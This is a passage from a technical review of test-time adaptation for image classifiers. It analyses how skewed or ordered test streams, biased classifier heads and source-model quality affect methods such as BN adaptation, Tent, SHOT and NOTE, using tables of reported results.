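Zhao and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The type of bird and the type of background are correlated in the training data, but much less so in the test data. The shift is mainly in the mix of backgrounds within each class. A model's score is its error on its worst combination of bird and background.

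BN adaptation raised this error from 29.1% to 38.1%. Burns and Steinhardt's example with two kinds of negative image predicts this sort of harm. Online Tent lowered the error to 24.2% and online TTT to 24.0%. Zhao and colleagues found that Tent's gain depended on an impractical way of choosing the settings, whereas TTT improved consistently.

### When skew cancels the gain from adaptation

BN adaptation has nothing to gain when images are uncorrupted, so those tests cannot show how much skew it tolerates when there is also corruption to correct. Jang and Chung combined skew with corruption by testing a ResNet-26, trained on balanced CIFAR-10, on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. They also tested it on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10.1, the new set of uncorrupted images. Their imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. At ratios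 of 1, 10 and 100, the most common class makes up 10%, 24% and 40% of the stream. The table gives accuracy.

| Test set and method | Ratio 1 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, source model | 71.7% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, BN adaptation | 85.2% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 86.3% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10.1, source model | 87.7% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10.1, BN adaptation | 85.6% | 77.8% | 64.6% |
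| CIFAR-10.1, Tent | 85.8% | 77.6% | 64.6% |

The source model's accuracy hardly changes under the long tail, so the images are not harder on average. On CIFAR-10-C, BN adaptation improves on the source model by 13.5 points on the balanced stream and 7.7 at a ratio of 10, but falls 4.4 points below it at a ratio of 100. Tent keeps more of its gain at a ratio of 10 and is one point below the source model at 100.

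Skew lowers the accuracy of BN adaptation by about the same amount on both test sets. Raising the ratio from 1 to 100 lowers it by 18.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 21.0 on CIFAR-10.1. In the two-class model, too, the error that a new class mix causes after re-centring does not depend on the size of the translation. But the test sets differ in how much BN adaptation helps without skew. It has no benefit on CIFAR-10.1 even then, while on CIFAR-10-C its benefit disappears when the share of the most common class reaches somewhere between 24% and 40%. There is therefore no single level of skew at which BN adaptation becomes harmful.

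BN adaptation can still improve accuracy when classes are naturally uneven. In PACS, class proportions differ between visual styles, yet BN adaptation raised accuracy from 60.7% to 72.5%.

#### The common class suffers most

Jang and Chung also tested a long-tailed class distribution and its reverse. BN adaptation badly damaged accuracy on aeroplanes when they were the most common class, but when trucks were the most common, accuracy on trucks fell instead. This rules out that aeroplanes are simply hard to adapt to, and it matches the Gaussian model.

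Jang and Chung report ordinary accuracy, which gives the most weight to the common class, whose accuracy fell. Class-averaged accuracy, which *DELTA* uses, would probably show a smaller loss on the same predictions.

### The same images in a different order

A stream can be balanced overall and still consist of skewed batches. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an ordered version of CIFAR-10-C, following a recipe from Gong and colleagues, and an ordered version of ImageNet-C. The table compares errors on the ordered and shuffled streams. It also includes MEMO, which makes altered copies of an image, averages the model's predictions on them and trains the model to lower the entropy of that average.

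| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 44.3% | 44.3% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| BN adaptation | 27.5% | 79.9% | 72.3% | 96.3% |
| Tent, online | 21.7% | 79.6% | 61.9% | 97.5% |
| SHOT, episodic | 21.6% | 41.3% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| SHOT, online | 21.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 93.5% |
| TTT, episodic | 20.9% | 27.8% | not tested | not tested |
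| TTT, online | 20.0% | 29.7% | not tested | not tested |
| MEMO, episodic | 38.1% | 12.7% | 81.3% | 70.7% |

On CIFAR-10-C, reordering the images turns BN adaptation's gain of 16.8 points into a loss of 35.6. Zhao and colleagues describe the ordered streams as continual shifts, so the corruption may also change within a stream. If it does, updates made on one corruption could affect how online Tent, SHOT and TTT perform on the next. BN adaptation keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so its failure comes from the order of the classes.

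TTT's results contradict the claim that adaptation helps only on matched streams. Its error rises when the images arrive in order, but the online version still beats the source model by 14.6 points. Part of the rise may come from how Zhao and colleagues ran TTT. Standard TTT adapts to each image separately, so the order doesn't matter, but they summed the gradients over each batch before updating so that every method used the same batch size.

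#### Why order appears to help MEMO

MEMO's error on CIFAR-10-C falls from 38.1% to 12.7% when the images arrive in order. On the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 streams, only MEMO had a lower error than the source model under the strongest skew (0.1% compared with 7.8%). A method that treated each image separately would have the same error in any order, so MEMO must be benefiting from the order itself. Zhao and colleagues instead credit the success of MEMO and TTT on the ordered stream to the methods' focus on individual images.

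MEMO's low error on ordered streams is probably due to the batches. Its gradients were added up over each batch, and its objective makes predictions more confident. If nearly all the images in a batch are cars, training can push the whole batch towards "car", which is mostly right. In a mixed batch, the same push would make many predictions wrong. When MEMO kept its updates on the shuffled CIFAR-10-C stream, its error was 85.2%. Zhao and colleagues also used the true labels to choose when to stop. Those labels aren't available in practice, so the low error on ordered streams is weak evidence that MEMO would work there.

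#### From mild to extreme ordering

Jang and Chung measured how the damage grows as the ordering gets stronger. They divided the stream into stretches, with each class dominating one stretch, so the stream as a whole stayed balanced. The table gives the accuracy of BN adaptation for different shares of the dominant class, which are calculated from Jang and Chung's imbalance ratios.

| Dataset | Source model | Balanced | Dominant class at 50–69% | 83–85% | 99.8% |
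|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 71.7% | 85.3% | 50.0% (at 69%) | 34.6% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.5% | 59.8% | 29.1% (at 67%) | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 31.5% | 19.8% (at 50%) | 8.4% | 3.4% |

On ImageNet-C, BN adaptation is still slightly better than the source model when a single class fills half of each stretch. On the two CIFAR sets, it is already far worse when a single class fills about two thirds. The 20.3% accuracy in the last column is almost the same as the 20.1% that Zhao and colleagues measured on their ordered CIFAR-10-C stream, where guessing would give 10%. When almost all the images in a batch belong to one class, the new statistics erase most of the information that distinguishes this class from the others.

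#### A different order can call for a different method

Jhawar and Wang provide the strictest test of order, because the two streams in each pair contain the same images, one in random order and the other in correlated order. For each stream, they used the true labels to find the best of five options: keeping the source model, BN adaptation, Tent, DeYO, and ROID, which repeatedly mixes the updated weights with the original ones.

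Reordering the images changed the best option in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. The source model's predictions are the same in either order, so the changes come entirely from how the adaptation methods respond to the order.

On DomainNet-126, keeping the source model was best on all 36 correlated streams, while ROID was best on most of the 54 streams in random order. Results on CIFAR-100-C are less uniform. Over all 675 test conditions, which also include changes in class proportions, the source model was best in 339, ROID in 277, Tent in 34, DeYO in 25 and BN adaptation in none.

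These counts show how often the best choice changes, but not how much worse a wrong choice performs. Jhawar and Wang classed 82 of the 157 changes on CIFAR-100-C and 27 of the 33 on DomainNet-126 as strong. In the other cases, the competing options may have been nearly equal. The counts also depend on how strongly Jhawar and Wang correlated the streams and on the one main family of source models they used, so the counts do not estimate how often the best choice would change in practice.

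The best option also depends on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C conditions, Jhawar and Wang found that the best option differed from the best at a batch size of 200 in 50% of cases with batches of 20, 31% with batches of 50, 17% with batches of 100 and 29% with batches of 500. An adaptation method that works in one system could therefore fail in another that receives the same images in the same order but processes them in smaller batches.

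### Skewed batches and transformers

Vision transformers with layer normalization do not compute statistics over the batch, so they avoid the main source of harm in BN adaptation. Results from 2026 suggest that skewed batches barely affect some adaptation methods for these models.

Cha and colleagues tested several methods on a quantized ViT-B. They ordered the full ImageNet-C test set so that one class dominated each stretch of the stream, following a sampler from the SAR paper that Jang and Chung also used. The ratio of the most likely class's probability to the least likely class's ranged from 1 to 500,000. At a ratio of 1,000, the dominant class fills about half of each batch.

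Their own method, QuAR, was 54.55% accurate on the balanced stream and 54.73% accurate under the most extreme imbalance. Over the same range of ratios, the accuracy of BN adaptation on Jang and Chung's ResNet-50 fell from 31.5% to 3.4%. Two other methods for quantized models were also robust. ZOA, which adjusts the normalization layers' scales and offsets without computing gradients, lost 0.8 points under strong skew. NEO, which re-centres the features just before the classifier head, was about as stable as QuAR but 3.5 points less accurate.

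The lack of BN layers cannot be the whole explanation, because QuAR and NEO also compute means over many images, much as BN adaptation does. They differ in how far back the averages reach. QuAR starts from the training statistics and gives every batch equal weight. Inside the transformer blocks, it corrects each batch using averages from earlier batches only, so a batch of cars never determines its own correction. In Cha and colleagues' test, the dominant class keeps changing, so the long average soon covers many classes and approaches the balanced mean.

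A lasting skew would be a harder test, because averaging over more images does not remove it. QuAR and NEO stay stable on these streams, which is good evidence that they can handle ordered images, but we can't infer from this how they would perform on the foggy motorway.

SPA, which trains the transformer with gradients, was the most accurate method on the balanced stream but was less stable. Its accuracy fell from 59.1% on a balanced subset of ImageNet-C to 52.6% under the most extreme imbalance, where the standard deviation over repeated runs was 4.2 points. It probably still improved on the unadapted model, which scored 47.7% on the balanced subset. The balanced figures come from 5,000 images per corruption and the skewed one from the full set, so the loss of 6.5 points is approximate. A transformer can therefore lose accuracy on skewed batches even though none of its layers normalizes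 over the batch.

### Are BN layers the main cause?

Skewed streams harm BN adaptation and Tent because both methods replace the source model's stored BN statistics with ones from a skewed batch or stream. Their errors on these streams are almost identical, and Burns and Steinhardt prevented most of BN adaptation's loss in accuracy by not adapting the deep BN layers. In contrast, the source models in the CIFAR experiments have the same BN layers, but skew barely affects them when they use their stored statistics.

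Training on unlabelled images is a separate cause of harm. It accounts for most of the harm from online SHOT on a network with BN, and SPA's drop in accuracy on a transformer is hard to explain without it. The amount of harm depends on the training objective, since online TTT also keeps its updates but loses far less accuracy than online SHOT.

It is harder to tell how much a different normalization layer would help by itself. A clean test would train the same network with BN and with layer normalization, then run the same adaptation method on the same skewed streams. Zhao and colleagues compared normalization layers only on shuffled, balanced streams, and Cha and colleagues ran their skew test only on a ViT-B. Before adaptation, that ViT-B is also far more accurate than Jang and Chung's ResNet-50, and a more accurate model should tolerate more skew when a method trains on its predictions.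 The difference between the ViT-B and ResNet-50 results therefore combines the effects of architecture, source model quality and adaptation method.

The problem can also appear outside BN layers, wherever a method subtracts an average over images of different kinds. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) corrects the features just before the classifier head, on streams that mix known classes with classes the model has never seen. Images of known and unknown classes can have different mean features, and a single correction would blend the two means. Yang and colleagues estimate a separate correction for each group, although they have to guess from the features which group an image belongs to.

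## Experiments that change the classifier being adapted

Most of the experiments so far changed the stream and adapted classifiers trained on balanced data. The mismatch can also come from the classifier, if it was trained on a different class mix or never learned good features. The main support for the claim that test-time adaptation helps only on a matched stream is an experiment in the *Pitfalls* benchmark. Its results support the claim for BN adaptation and Tent, but not for SHOT.

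### A skewed head on four streams

Zhao and colleagues froze a well-trained feature extractor and trained a new linear head on Dirichlet-skewed data. The model had good features but was strongly biased toward a few classes. They tested it on the four streams of CIFAR-10-C images introduced earlier, all at the highest severity. The matched stream and the stream with a different skew both used alpha = 0.1, the mildly skewed stream used alpha = 1, and the fourth was uniform.

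The table shows the error and includes T3A, which keeps the feature extractor fixed and adjusts each class's prototype using features from the test images.

| Method | Matched | Different skew | Mild skew | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 12.6% | 96.5% | 79.9% | 76.1% |
| BN adaptation | 7.9% | 98.4% | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| Tent | 7.0% | 98.1% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| SHOT | 5.4% | 95.0% | 72.1% | 67.4% |
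| TTT | 6.3% | 96.7% | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| MEMO | 10.1% | 97.4% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| T3A | 22.0% | 96.0% | 77.5% | 74.8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the methods help only when the stream resembles the head's training data, and that otherwise they do harm or bring marginal gains. BN adaptation and Tent fit this description, lowering the error on the matched stream by 4.7 and 5.6 points, respectively, and raising it on the other three. MEMO follows the same pattern.

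SHOT lowers the error on all four streams, by 8.7 points on the uniform stream and 7.2 on the matched one. The 8.7-point reduction is hard to call marginal when BN adaptation's 4.7-point reduction on the matched stream counts as a success. In relative terms, though, SHOT removes 57% of the source model's errors on the matched stream but only 11% on the uniform one. TTT also lowers the error on the uniform stream, by 2.6 points. T3A shows the opposite of the claimed pattern, adding 9.4 points of error on the matched stream and removing a little on the others. Altogether, 8 of the 18 results on mismatched streams are improvements.

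The table does support a weaker claim. On the mismatched streams, no method comes close to repairing the classifier.

### Why the error stays high

A model gets every image of a class it never predicts wrong, so its error is at least the share of the stream that such classes make up. For example, if a head learned from 60% cars, 30% dogs and 10% ships and predicts only those three classes, this lower bound is zero on a stream with the same mix but 70% on the uniform ten-class stream. On the uniform stream, even a method that removed the corruption completely could lower such a head's error from 76.1% by at most 6.1 points.

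Neither points nor percentages compare the matched and uniform streams fairly. Adaptation can remove at most 12.6 points of error on the matched stream, because that is all the error the source model makes there. On the uniform stream, most of the source model's error probably comes from the head, not the corruption. The stream with a different skew allows almost no comparison, since the source model classifies only 3.5% of its images correctly.

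Methods that train the feature extractor can get below the floor, because a fixed head still predicts a rare class if the features move far enough in that class's direction. SHOT reaches 32.6% accuracy on the uniform stream. Each of the ten classes supplies only 10% of the images, so SHOT must be classifying some images correctly in at least four classes.

SHOT's diversity term can explain its result. A head that has correctly learned the earlier mix, with one class at 70% and nine at 3.33% each, multiplies the odds of the common class over any rare class by 21. An image that looks ten times more like a rare class therefore gets odds of 2.1 to 1 for the common class. Those odds are right on the matched stream, but on a uniform stream the image is ten times more likely to belong to the rare class. Entropy minimization moves the prediction towards the common class on both streams.

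With the diversity term, an image's prediction moves towards the common class only if its odds of the common class over the rare one exceed the ratio of the two classes' average predictions. Suppose that on the uniform stream the biased head gives the common class 40% on average and each rare class 6.7%, a ratio of 6 to 1. The image's odds of 2.1 to 1 are lower, so its prediction moves towards the rare class, which is correct. The diversity term relies on all classes being equally common, which they are on this stream.

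The same calculation suggests why the term does so little damage on the matched stream, where the ratio of average predictions is about 21 to 1 and cancels the factor of 21 from the head. An image then moves towards the common class whenever it looks more like that class, whereas with a balanced head on the same stream it would have to look 21 times more like it. Zhao and colleagues also restricted SHOT's pseudo-labels to predictions with more than 90% confidence, and a matched head should get most of those right.

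Relearning the head is a more direct way around the floor. *On-target Adaptation* (2021) takes ResNets trained on long-tailed data, freezes their features, and recalibrates the head on balanced test images using pseudo-labels. On the long-tailed datasets ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist-18, its results are comparable to those of methods that correct the imbalance during training, and better in three of four cases for classes with fewer than 20 training images. The test images have no added corruption, so the pseudo-labels are probably more reliable than they would be on CIFAR-10-C.

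### Why BN adaptation helps on a skewed stream

BN adaptation's success on the matched stream is surprising because that stream is heavily skewed. At the same alpha, BN adaptation raised a balanced classifier's error to 64.5% on clean images, but here the error is 7.9% on severely corrupted images. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference. The stored statistics cannot have reduced the effect of the skew, because they had no weight in the normalization.

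The two-class Gaussian model offers two possible explanations. One is that the head's preference for the common class hides some of the damage. Re-centring on a skewed stream moves the common class towards the threshold, but a head that favours this class has a threshold further from it. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and seven eighths of the images negative, the error after re-centring is 27% for a balanced head and 14% for a skewed head.

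Alternatively, the head may have learned from features that the BN layers had already normalized with skewed statistics. In common software, even when a network's weights are frozen, its BN layers keep using batch statistics and updating their stored averages until the user switches them to evaluation mode. If that happened here, a test batch with the same class mix would reproduce the training conditions, and re-centring would remove only the corruption. In the Gaussian model, the error would then be 1.4% on the matched stream, however large the translation, and about 25% on a balanced one.

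BN adaptation raised the error by 4.6 points on the uniform stream, which favours the explanation based on skewed statistics. If the head had learned from features normalized with balanced statistics, adaptation on this stream would only have corrected the corruption and should have lowered the error.

### Two mismatches in one experiment

All four columns of the table use the same head, so moving from the matched stream to the uniform one both changes the batch statistics and makes the head's class bias wrong for the stream. Separating the two effects would require running a balanced head on the same four streams. Other experiments provide part of this comparison for BN adaptation. The table shows how many points BN adaptation adds to the error on CIFAR-10-C. The balanced classifier's result on the skewed stream comes from Jang and Chung, at their imbalance ratio of 100.

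| Classifier | Uniform stream | Skewed stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on balanced data | −16.8 | +4.4 |
| Head trained on skewed data | +4.6 | −4.7 (same skew) |

The four results come from different models and different kinds of skew, so their sizes are not comparable. But their signs agree with the claim, since BN adaptation helps when the stream has the same class mix as the training data and hurts when it does not, even if the stream is balanced.

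Adaptation can still hurt after much of the head's bias has been removed. Park, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, trained source models on long-tailed data with balanced softmax. This adds the logarithm of each class's training share to its score during training but not at test time, so the scores need not favour the common classes. On CIFAR-10-C, most adaptation methods still performed worse than the source model when the label shift was severe. A correction of this kind, which *DELTA* proposes for skewed training data, is evidently not enough by itself.

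Park and colleagues also argue that entropy minimization strengthens an existing bias towards the common classes, as in the calculation above. The skewed-head experiment does not show this clearly. Tent's error is 0.3 to 1.4 points lower than BN adaptation's on every stream, including the uniform one, so its entropy training helps slightly throughout. The benchmark uses the true labels to choose settings, which may have limited how much the bias grew.

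### Better feature extractors

Zhao and colleagues studied the feature extractor separately by saving copies of a ResNet-26 at many points during training. They froze each copy's feature extractor, gave it a head trained on balanced data and adapted the model to CIFAR-10-C. Models that were more accurate before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. This held for BN adaptation, Tent, SHOT and T3A, though SHOT made some of the weakest models worse.

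A strong correlation between accuracy before and after adaptation does not by itself show that better models gain more, because the correlation would be perfect if adaptation did nothing. The evidence for larger gains is the shape of the relationship, which Zhao and colleagues describe with a quadratic curve, and SHOT's failures on models with low initial accuracy.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) weakened source models by adding Gaussian noise to their weights. In most cases, a noisier source model led to lower accuracy after adaptation, which the paper presents as agreeing with Zhao and colleagues. Again, some of this loss must come from the source model being less accurate before adaptation. The paper also tested a version in which a fixed copy of the source model, the teacher, guides the copy that adapts. The teacher may be inaccurate, but the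 adapting copy's mistakes cannot make it worse. This version was no more sensitive to the noise than the original methods, and sometimes less.

#### Why a weaker start can bring a larger gain

The larger gains under severe corruption in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* seem to contradict these results. That study adapted one WideResNet to all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised average accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest. BN adaptation and Tent each lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the source model was already about 90% accurate.

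The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. The WideResNet study keeps the model fixed, and accuracy falls as the corruption gets worse. New BN statistics can undo much of that damage, so adaptation can recover more accuracy when the starting accuracy is low. In the checkpoint study, the images stay the same and accuracy is low because the network has not yet learned to tell the classes apart, and changing the normalization can't supply the features it lacks.

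The type of normalization also determines how much adaptation can improve a low score. The table compares three source models from the *Pitfalls* benchmark under online adaptation on balanced CIFAR-10-C streams.

| Source model | Source error | Tent | SHOT | TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, batch normalization | 44.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| ResNet-26, group normalization | 30.9% | 36.8% | 20.8% | 20.2% |
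| Small ViT, layer normalization | 14.2% | 8.1% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

The network with BN starts with the highest error, but Tent more than halves it. On the ResNet with group normalization, Tent fails where the source error is above 40%. The small ViT also has no BN layers, but its source error is at most 33.3% on any corruption, and Tent lowers the error on all 15 corruptions. SHOT and TTT improve both networks without BN, so the group-normalized ResNet is good enough for some methods to adapt. These results only suggest that Tent needs a good source model, because the ViT differs from the ResNets in more than accuracy.

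### Models trained with strong augmentation

Training on altered images is another way to improve a source model. Zhao and colleagues compared five training policies: no augmentation, standard crops and flips, MixUp, AugMix and PixMix. MixUp blends pairs of training images, AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image, and PixMix blends training images with fractals and other complex pictures. They again saved checkpoints throughout training for each policy.

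Training with AugMix or PixMix made the models much more accurate on CIFAR-10-C before adaptation. Adaptation then improved these models only a little, whereas it improved models trained with standard augmentation or none a lot. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a ResNet-26, a WideResNet and CCT, a compact relative of the ViT, so it does not depend on one architecture.

Their description of strong augmentation as bad for test-time adaptation is misleading as practical advice. Someone choosing a model should care about the final error, and by that measure strong augmentation is a good choice. When all the models were fully trained, those with AugMix and PixMix still had the highest accuracy after adaptation. Rusak and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-C, where the strongly augmented ResNet-50 gained less from entropy minimization but still finished with a lower error.

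The gain is probably smaller because augmentation and adaptation correct many of the same mistakes. A network that has learned to ignore noise and blur benefits less from new channel statistics. The checkpoints also allow comparisons between models that have similar accuracy before adaptation but may make different kinds of errors. A half-trained AugMix model and a fully trained plain model may make equally many errors on corrupted images. The plain model's errors come largely from the corruption, which adaptation can repair, while the AugMix model may not yet recognize the objects at all.

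### Confident mistakes

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on two digit datasets, training a model on each and testing it on the other. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers. A model trained on SVHN misclassified 18.2% of the MNIST digits. BN adaptation lowered the error rate to 15.7%, and Tent lowered it to 10.0% after one pass through the test set and 8.2% after ten.

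In the other direction, from MNIST to SVHN, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, as mentioned earlier. Before adaptation, the source model's error was well below the 90% expected from chance. The house numbers also contain enough information for a much better result, since a method that trained on both the labelled MNIST digits and the unlabelled house numbers reached an error of 38.7%.

A network trained on plain handwritten digits can classify them without learning features that survive colour, clutter and neighbouring digits. Many of its confident predictions on SVHN are therefore likely to be wrong, and Tent reinforces them. The class mix probably isn't the main reason for the failure. Ones are about three times as common as nines in SVHN, but this mismatch exists in both directions of transfer, and Tent succeeded in one of them.

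However, high source error alone doesn't predict failure. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects has to recognize photographs, the source error was 56.1%. Tent lowered it to 45.6%, and to 39.6% when Wang and colleagues updated every layer except the head.

Confidence is also a poor guide when a model relies on a feature that stops being informative. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), the paper that introduced DeYO, examined this on Waterbirds. Within the worst combination of bird and background, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the network's attention showed that its confident mistakes came mostly from looking at the background. Entropy-based methods then lowered accuracy on this group to below the source model's. (Online Tent did improve in the *Pitfalls* results, but with settings chosen impractically.)

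The paper derives which images do harm in a linear model. Let v be an image's features, θ the weights and ŷ the predicted label, +1 or −1. Lowering the image's entropy moves θ in the direction ŷ·v. If m₊ and m₋ are the mean features of the two classes in the test data, the gap between their mean scores is θ·(m₊ − m₋). The update narrows this gap when

ŷ · v·(m₊ − m₋) < 0

Suppose that at test time, positive images score 0.5 higher than negative ones on shape but 0.2 lower on background. In training, a high background value was a sign of a positive image, so an image with shape 0.1 and background 0.9 may get a confident positive label. The expression is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.13 for this image, so training on it brings the classes closer together. For an image with shape 0.8 and background 0.3, the expression is +0.34, and training on the image helps. The model may be equally confident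 about both images, so an entropy filter would keep both.

### Early gains and later losses

Tent can improve accuracy even without the images that a model initially classifies correctly, although these images should matter most if entropy minimization reinforces the model's current predictions. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this on ImageNet-C images with moderate Gaussian noise. They adapted a model with Tent on one part of the images and measured its accuracy on the rest. The accuracy gain was 12.38% when they adapted on every image in the first part, 10.50% when they removed the images that the model initially classified correctly, and 7.88% when they removed all images whose correct label was among the model's ten most probable classes.

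Tent can therefore learn from images that the model initially misclassifies. This suggests that the arrangement of the features matters more than the number of correct predictions. If misclassified images of the same class lie close together, training can move them as a group, and the model may then classify some of them correctly and use them to guide later updates. The experiment removed images without changing the model, so it does not show that source quality is irrelevant.

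Press and colleagues followed this arrangement over 50,000 updates of a ResNet-50, on three collections of corrupted ImageNet images. They measured how tightly the test features clustered and how far the cluster centres lay from the class means of clean images. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. While accuracy was rising, the centres stayed close to the clean class means, and tighter clusters correlated with larger accuracy gains (0.70). Later the centres drifted away, and accuracy fell more where they drifted further (correlation −0.79).

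A simple explanation is that Tent keeps the head fixed, with class regions learned from the training features. Tighter clusters help as long as they stay in the right regions, but if a cluster drifts into another class's region, the head mislabels the whole cluster. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, since something else could cause both the drift and the errors.

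The turning point varied with the test data, so no fixed number of updates is safe for every stream. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reports no collapse over 256 batches that cycled through six corruptions, but that is short compared with 50,000 updates. Taking too many steps on each batch can also reduce accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of steps per batch for SHOT on noisy CIFAR-10-C images, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.9%, then fell to 68.4%.

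Adapting the same source model to the same images can give different results depending on the random seed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* reports five DeYO runs that differed only in seed, including the two compared earlier. All five adapted to one image at a time, and their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The adapted parameters were on average 0.92 from the source model and 0.51 from each other, so the runs had reached clearly different solutions. Because the seed alone changed accuracy by up to 12 points, a single run per source model would be weak evidence of which model adapts better in that setting.

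## Tests of methods designed for skewed or ordered streams

Methods designed for skewed or ordered streams also help show why adaptation hurts, because if changing one component of a method removes the harm, that component caused at least part of it. For source models trained on balanced data, protecting the normalization statistics removes most of the harm, while a safer training objective alone removes very little. Nearly every successful repair has a drawback, such as needing labelled source data, adding a training stage or lowering accuracy on matched streams.

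### Mixing training and test statistics

Schneider and colleagues mix training and test statistics with one weight for the whole network. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, instead give each channel its own weight α, between 0 and 1, and normalize with

μ̃ = α · μ + (1 − α) · μₛ

σ̃² = α · σ² + (1 − α) · σₛ² + α(1 − α) · (μ − μₛ)²

Here μ and σ² come from the test batch, and μₛ and σₛ² from training. The last term is the extra variance that arises when two groups with different means are pooled. Lim and colleagues set the weights before deployment, in two steps:

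1. Run each labelled training image through the network twice, once clean and once altered, and compare the gradients for each channel's scale and offset. A channel whose gradients point in different directions is sensitive to image appearance and gets a high initial α.
2. Train only the weights, using altered training images and their labels, with a penalty for moving far from the initial values.

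The trained weights decrease with depth, so the deep layers mostly keep their training statistics. Neither step uses a skewed batch, so any protection against skew is a by-product. The table shows the error on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 64.

| Stream | Source model | BN adaptation | TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 18.3% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Sorted by class | 18.3% | 76.7% | 35.1% |

On the sorted stream, TTN avoids 71% of the error that BN adaptation adds, but its error is still nearly twice the source model's. Its weights are fixed, so it gives a batch that contains only one class the same weight as any other batch. TTN loses no accuracy on the shuffled stream, although the error with Schneider and colleagues' single weight is almost as low, at 12.3%.

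### Adapting only some channels

Channels that respond very differently to different classes are the ones most likely to mistake a new class mix for a corruption. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, find these channels and leave them unadapted:

1. Before deployment, run labelled images of one class at a time through the network. For each channel, record (μ_c − μₛ)² + (σ_c − σₛ)², which measures how far its statistics on class c are from its overall training statistics.
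2. For a test batch, average these distances over the classes. In each layer, keep the training statistics in the channels with the largest averages and use batch statistics in the rest. The share of channels that keep their training statistics rises steadily from 0% in the first BN layer to 100% in the last.
3. Use the resulting predictions to estimate the class proportions, weight the distances by them, and repeat the selection.

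The wheel channel from the earlier examples has a distance of about 3.4 on cars but only 0.2 on frogs. A surplus of cars would therefore distort its statistics much more than a surplus of frogs, which is why the third step weights the distances.

The table shows results for severely corrupted CIFAR-10-C images in batches of 500. The last two columns give the change in accuracy from the source model, in points.

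| Classes in the batch | Source accuracy | BN adaptation | Channel selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | −42.2 | +3.8 |
| 3 | 55.4% | −3.5 | +16.9 |
| 5 | 56.5% | +9.0 | +19.1 |
| 10 | 53.1% | +25.2 | +23.1 |

Channel selection loses 2.1 points of accuracy on the balanced batches and gains far more on the other batches. But it lowered accuracy by 8.0 points on uncorrupted images of a single class. It also needs labelled training data before deployment and takes about twice as long per batch as BN adaptation.

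Vianna and colleagues also measured each part's contribution on corrupted single-class batches. Keeping the depth rule but choosing channels at random reduced the loss from 42.2 points to 14.1. Choosing channels by their class distances reduced it to 1.3, and weighting by the estimated class proportions turned it into the gain of 3.8. The depth rule alone accounts for about 60% of the recovery, which strongly supports Burns and Steinhardt's finding that adapting the deep layers causes most of the harm.

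The same paper includes a medical example, a classifier trained on ultrasound images of which 84% came from patients with fatty livers. On other images from the same source with the same class proportions, BN adaptation raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.1%. As in the skewed-head experiment, it lowered accuracy when the two classes were equally common, here from 71.9% to 67.2%. When every liver was healthy, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 21.9%.

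### Normalizing each image separately

NOTE, the method of Gong and colleagues, replaces BN with instance-aware batch normalization, which does not use batch statistics to normalize an image. For each channel, the layer compares the image's mean over the L grid positions with the stored training mean. It uses the stored mean unless the two differ by more than 4σₛ/√L, where σₛ is the channel's stored standard deviation. Beyond that tolerance, it shifts the stored mean toward the image's mean by the excess. For a standard deviation of 1 and an 8 × 8 grid, the tolerance is 0.5. If the image's mean is 0.3 above the stored mean, the layer subtracts the stored mean. If it is 2 above, the layer subtracts the stored mean plus 1.5. It treats the variance in a similar way.

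The tolerance matters because an image's mean also contains information about its class. When NOTE's memory was used, removing the tolerance raised the error on ordered CIFAR-100-C from 47.0% to 52.5%.

With this layer and no further adaptation, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 24.6%, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary source model. The error was the same on the ordered and shuffled streams because the prediction for each image doesn't depend on the others. Some of the improvement may come from training, because the network has to be trained with the new layer from the start. This requirement is also the method's main drawback, since it rules out most existing models.

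### Choosing which images to learn from

NOTE's other component is a memory of 64 test images, which it fills with roughly equal numbers from each predicted class:

1. Predict the class of each new image, and store the image if the memory has room.
2. If the memory is full and the new image's class is not among the most common there, replace a random image from a most common class.
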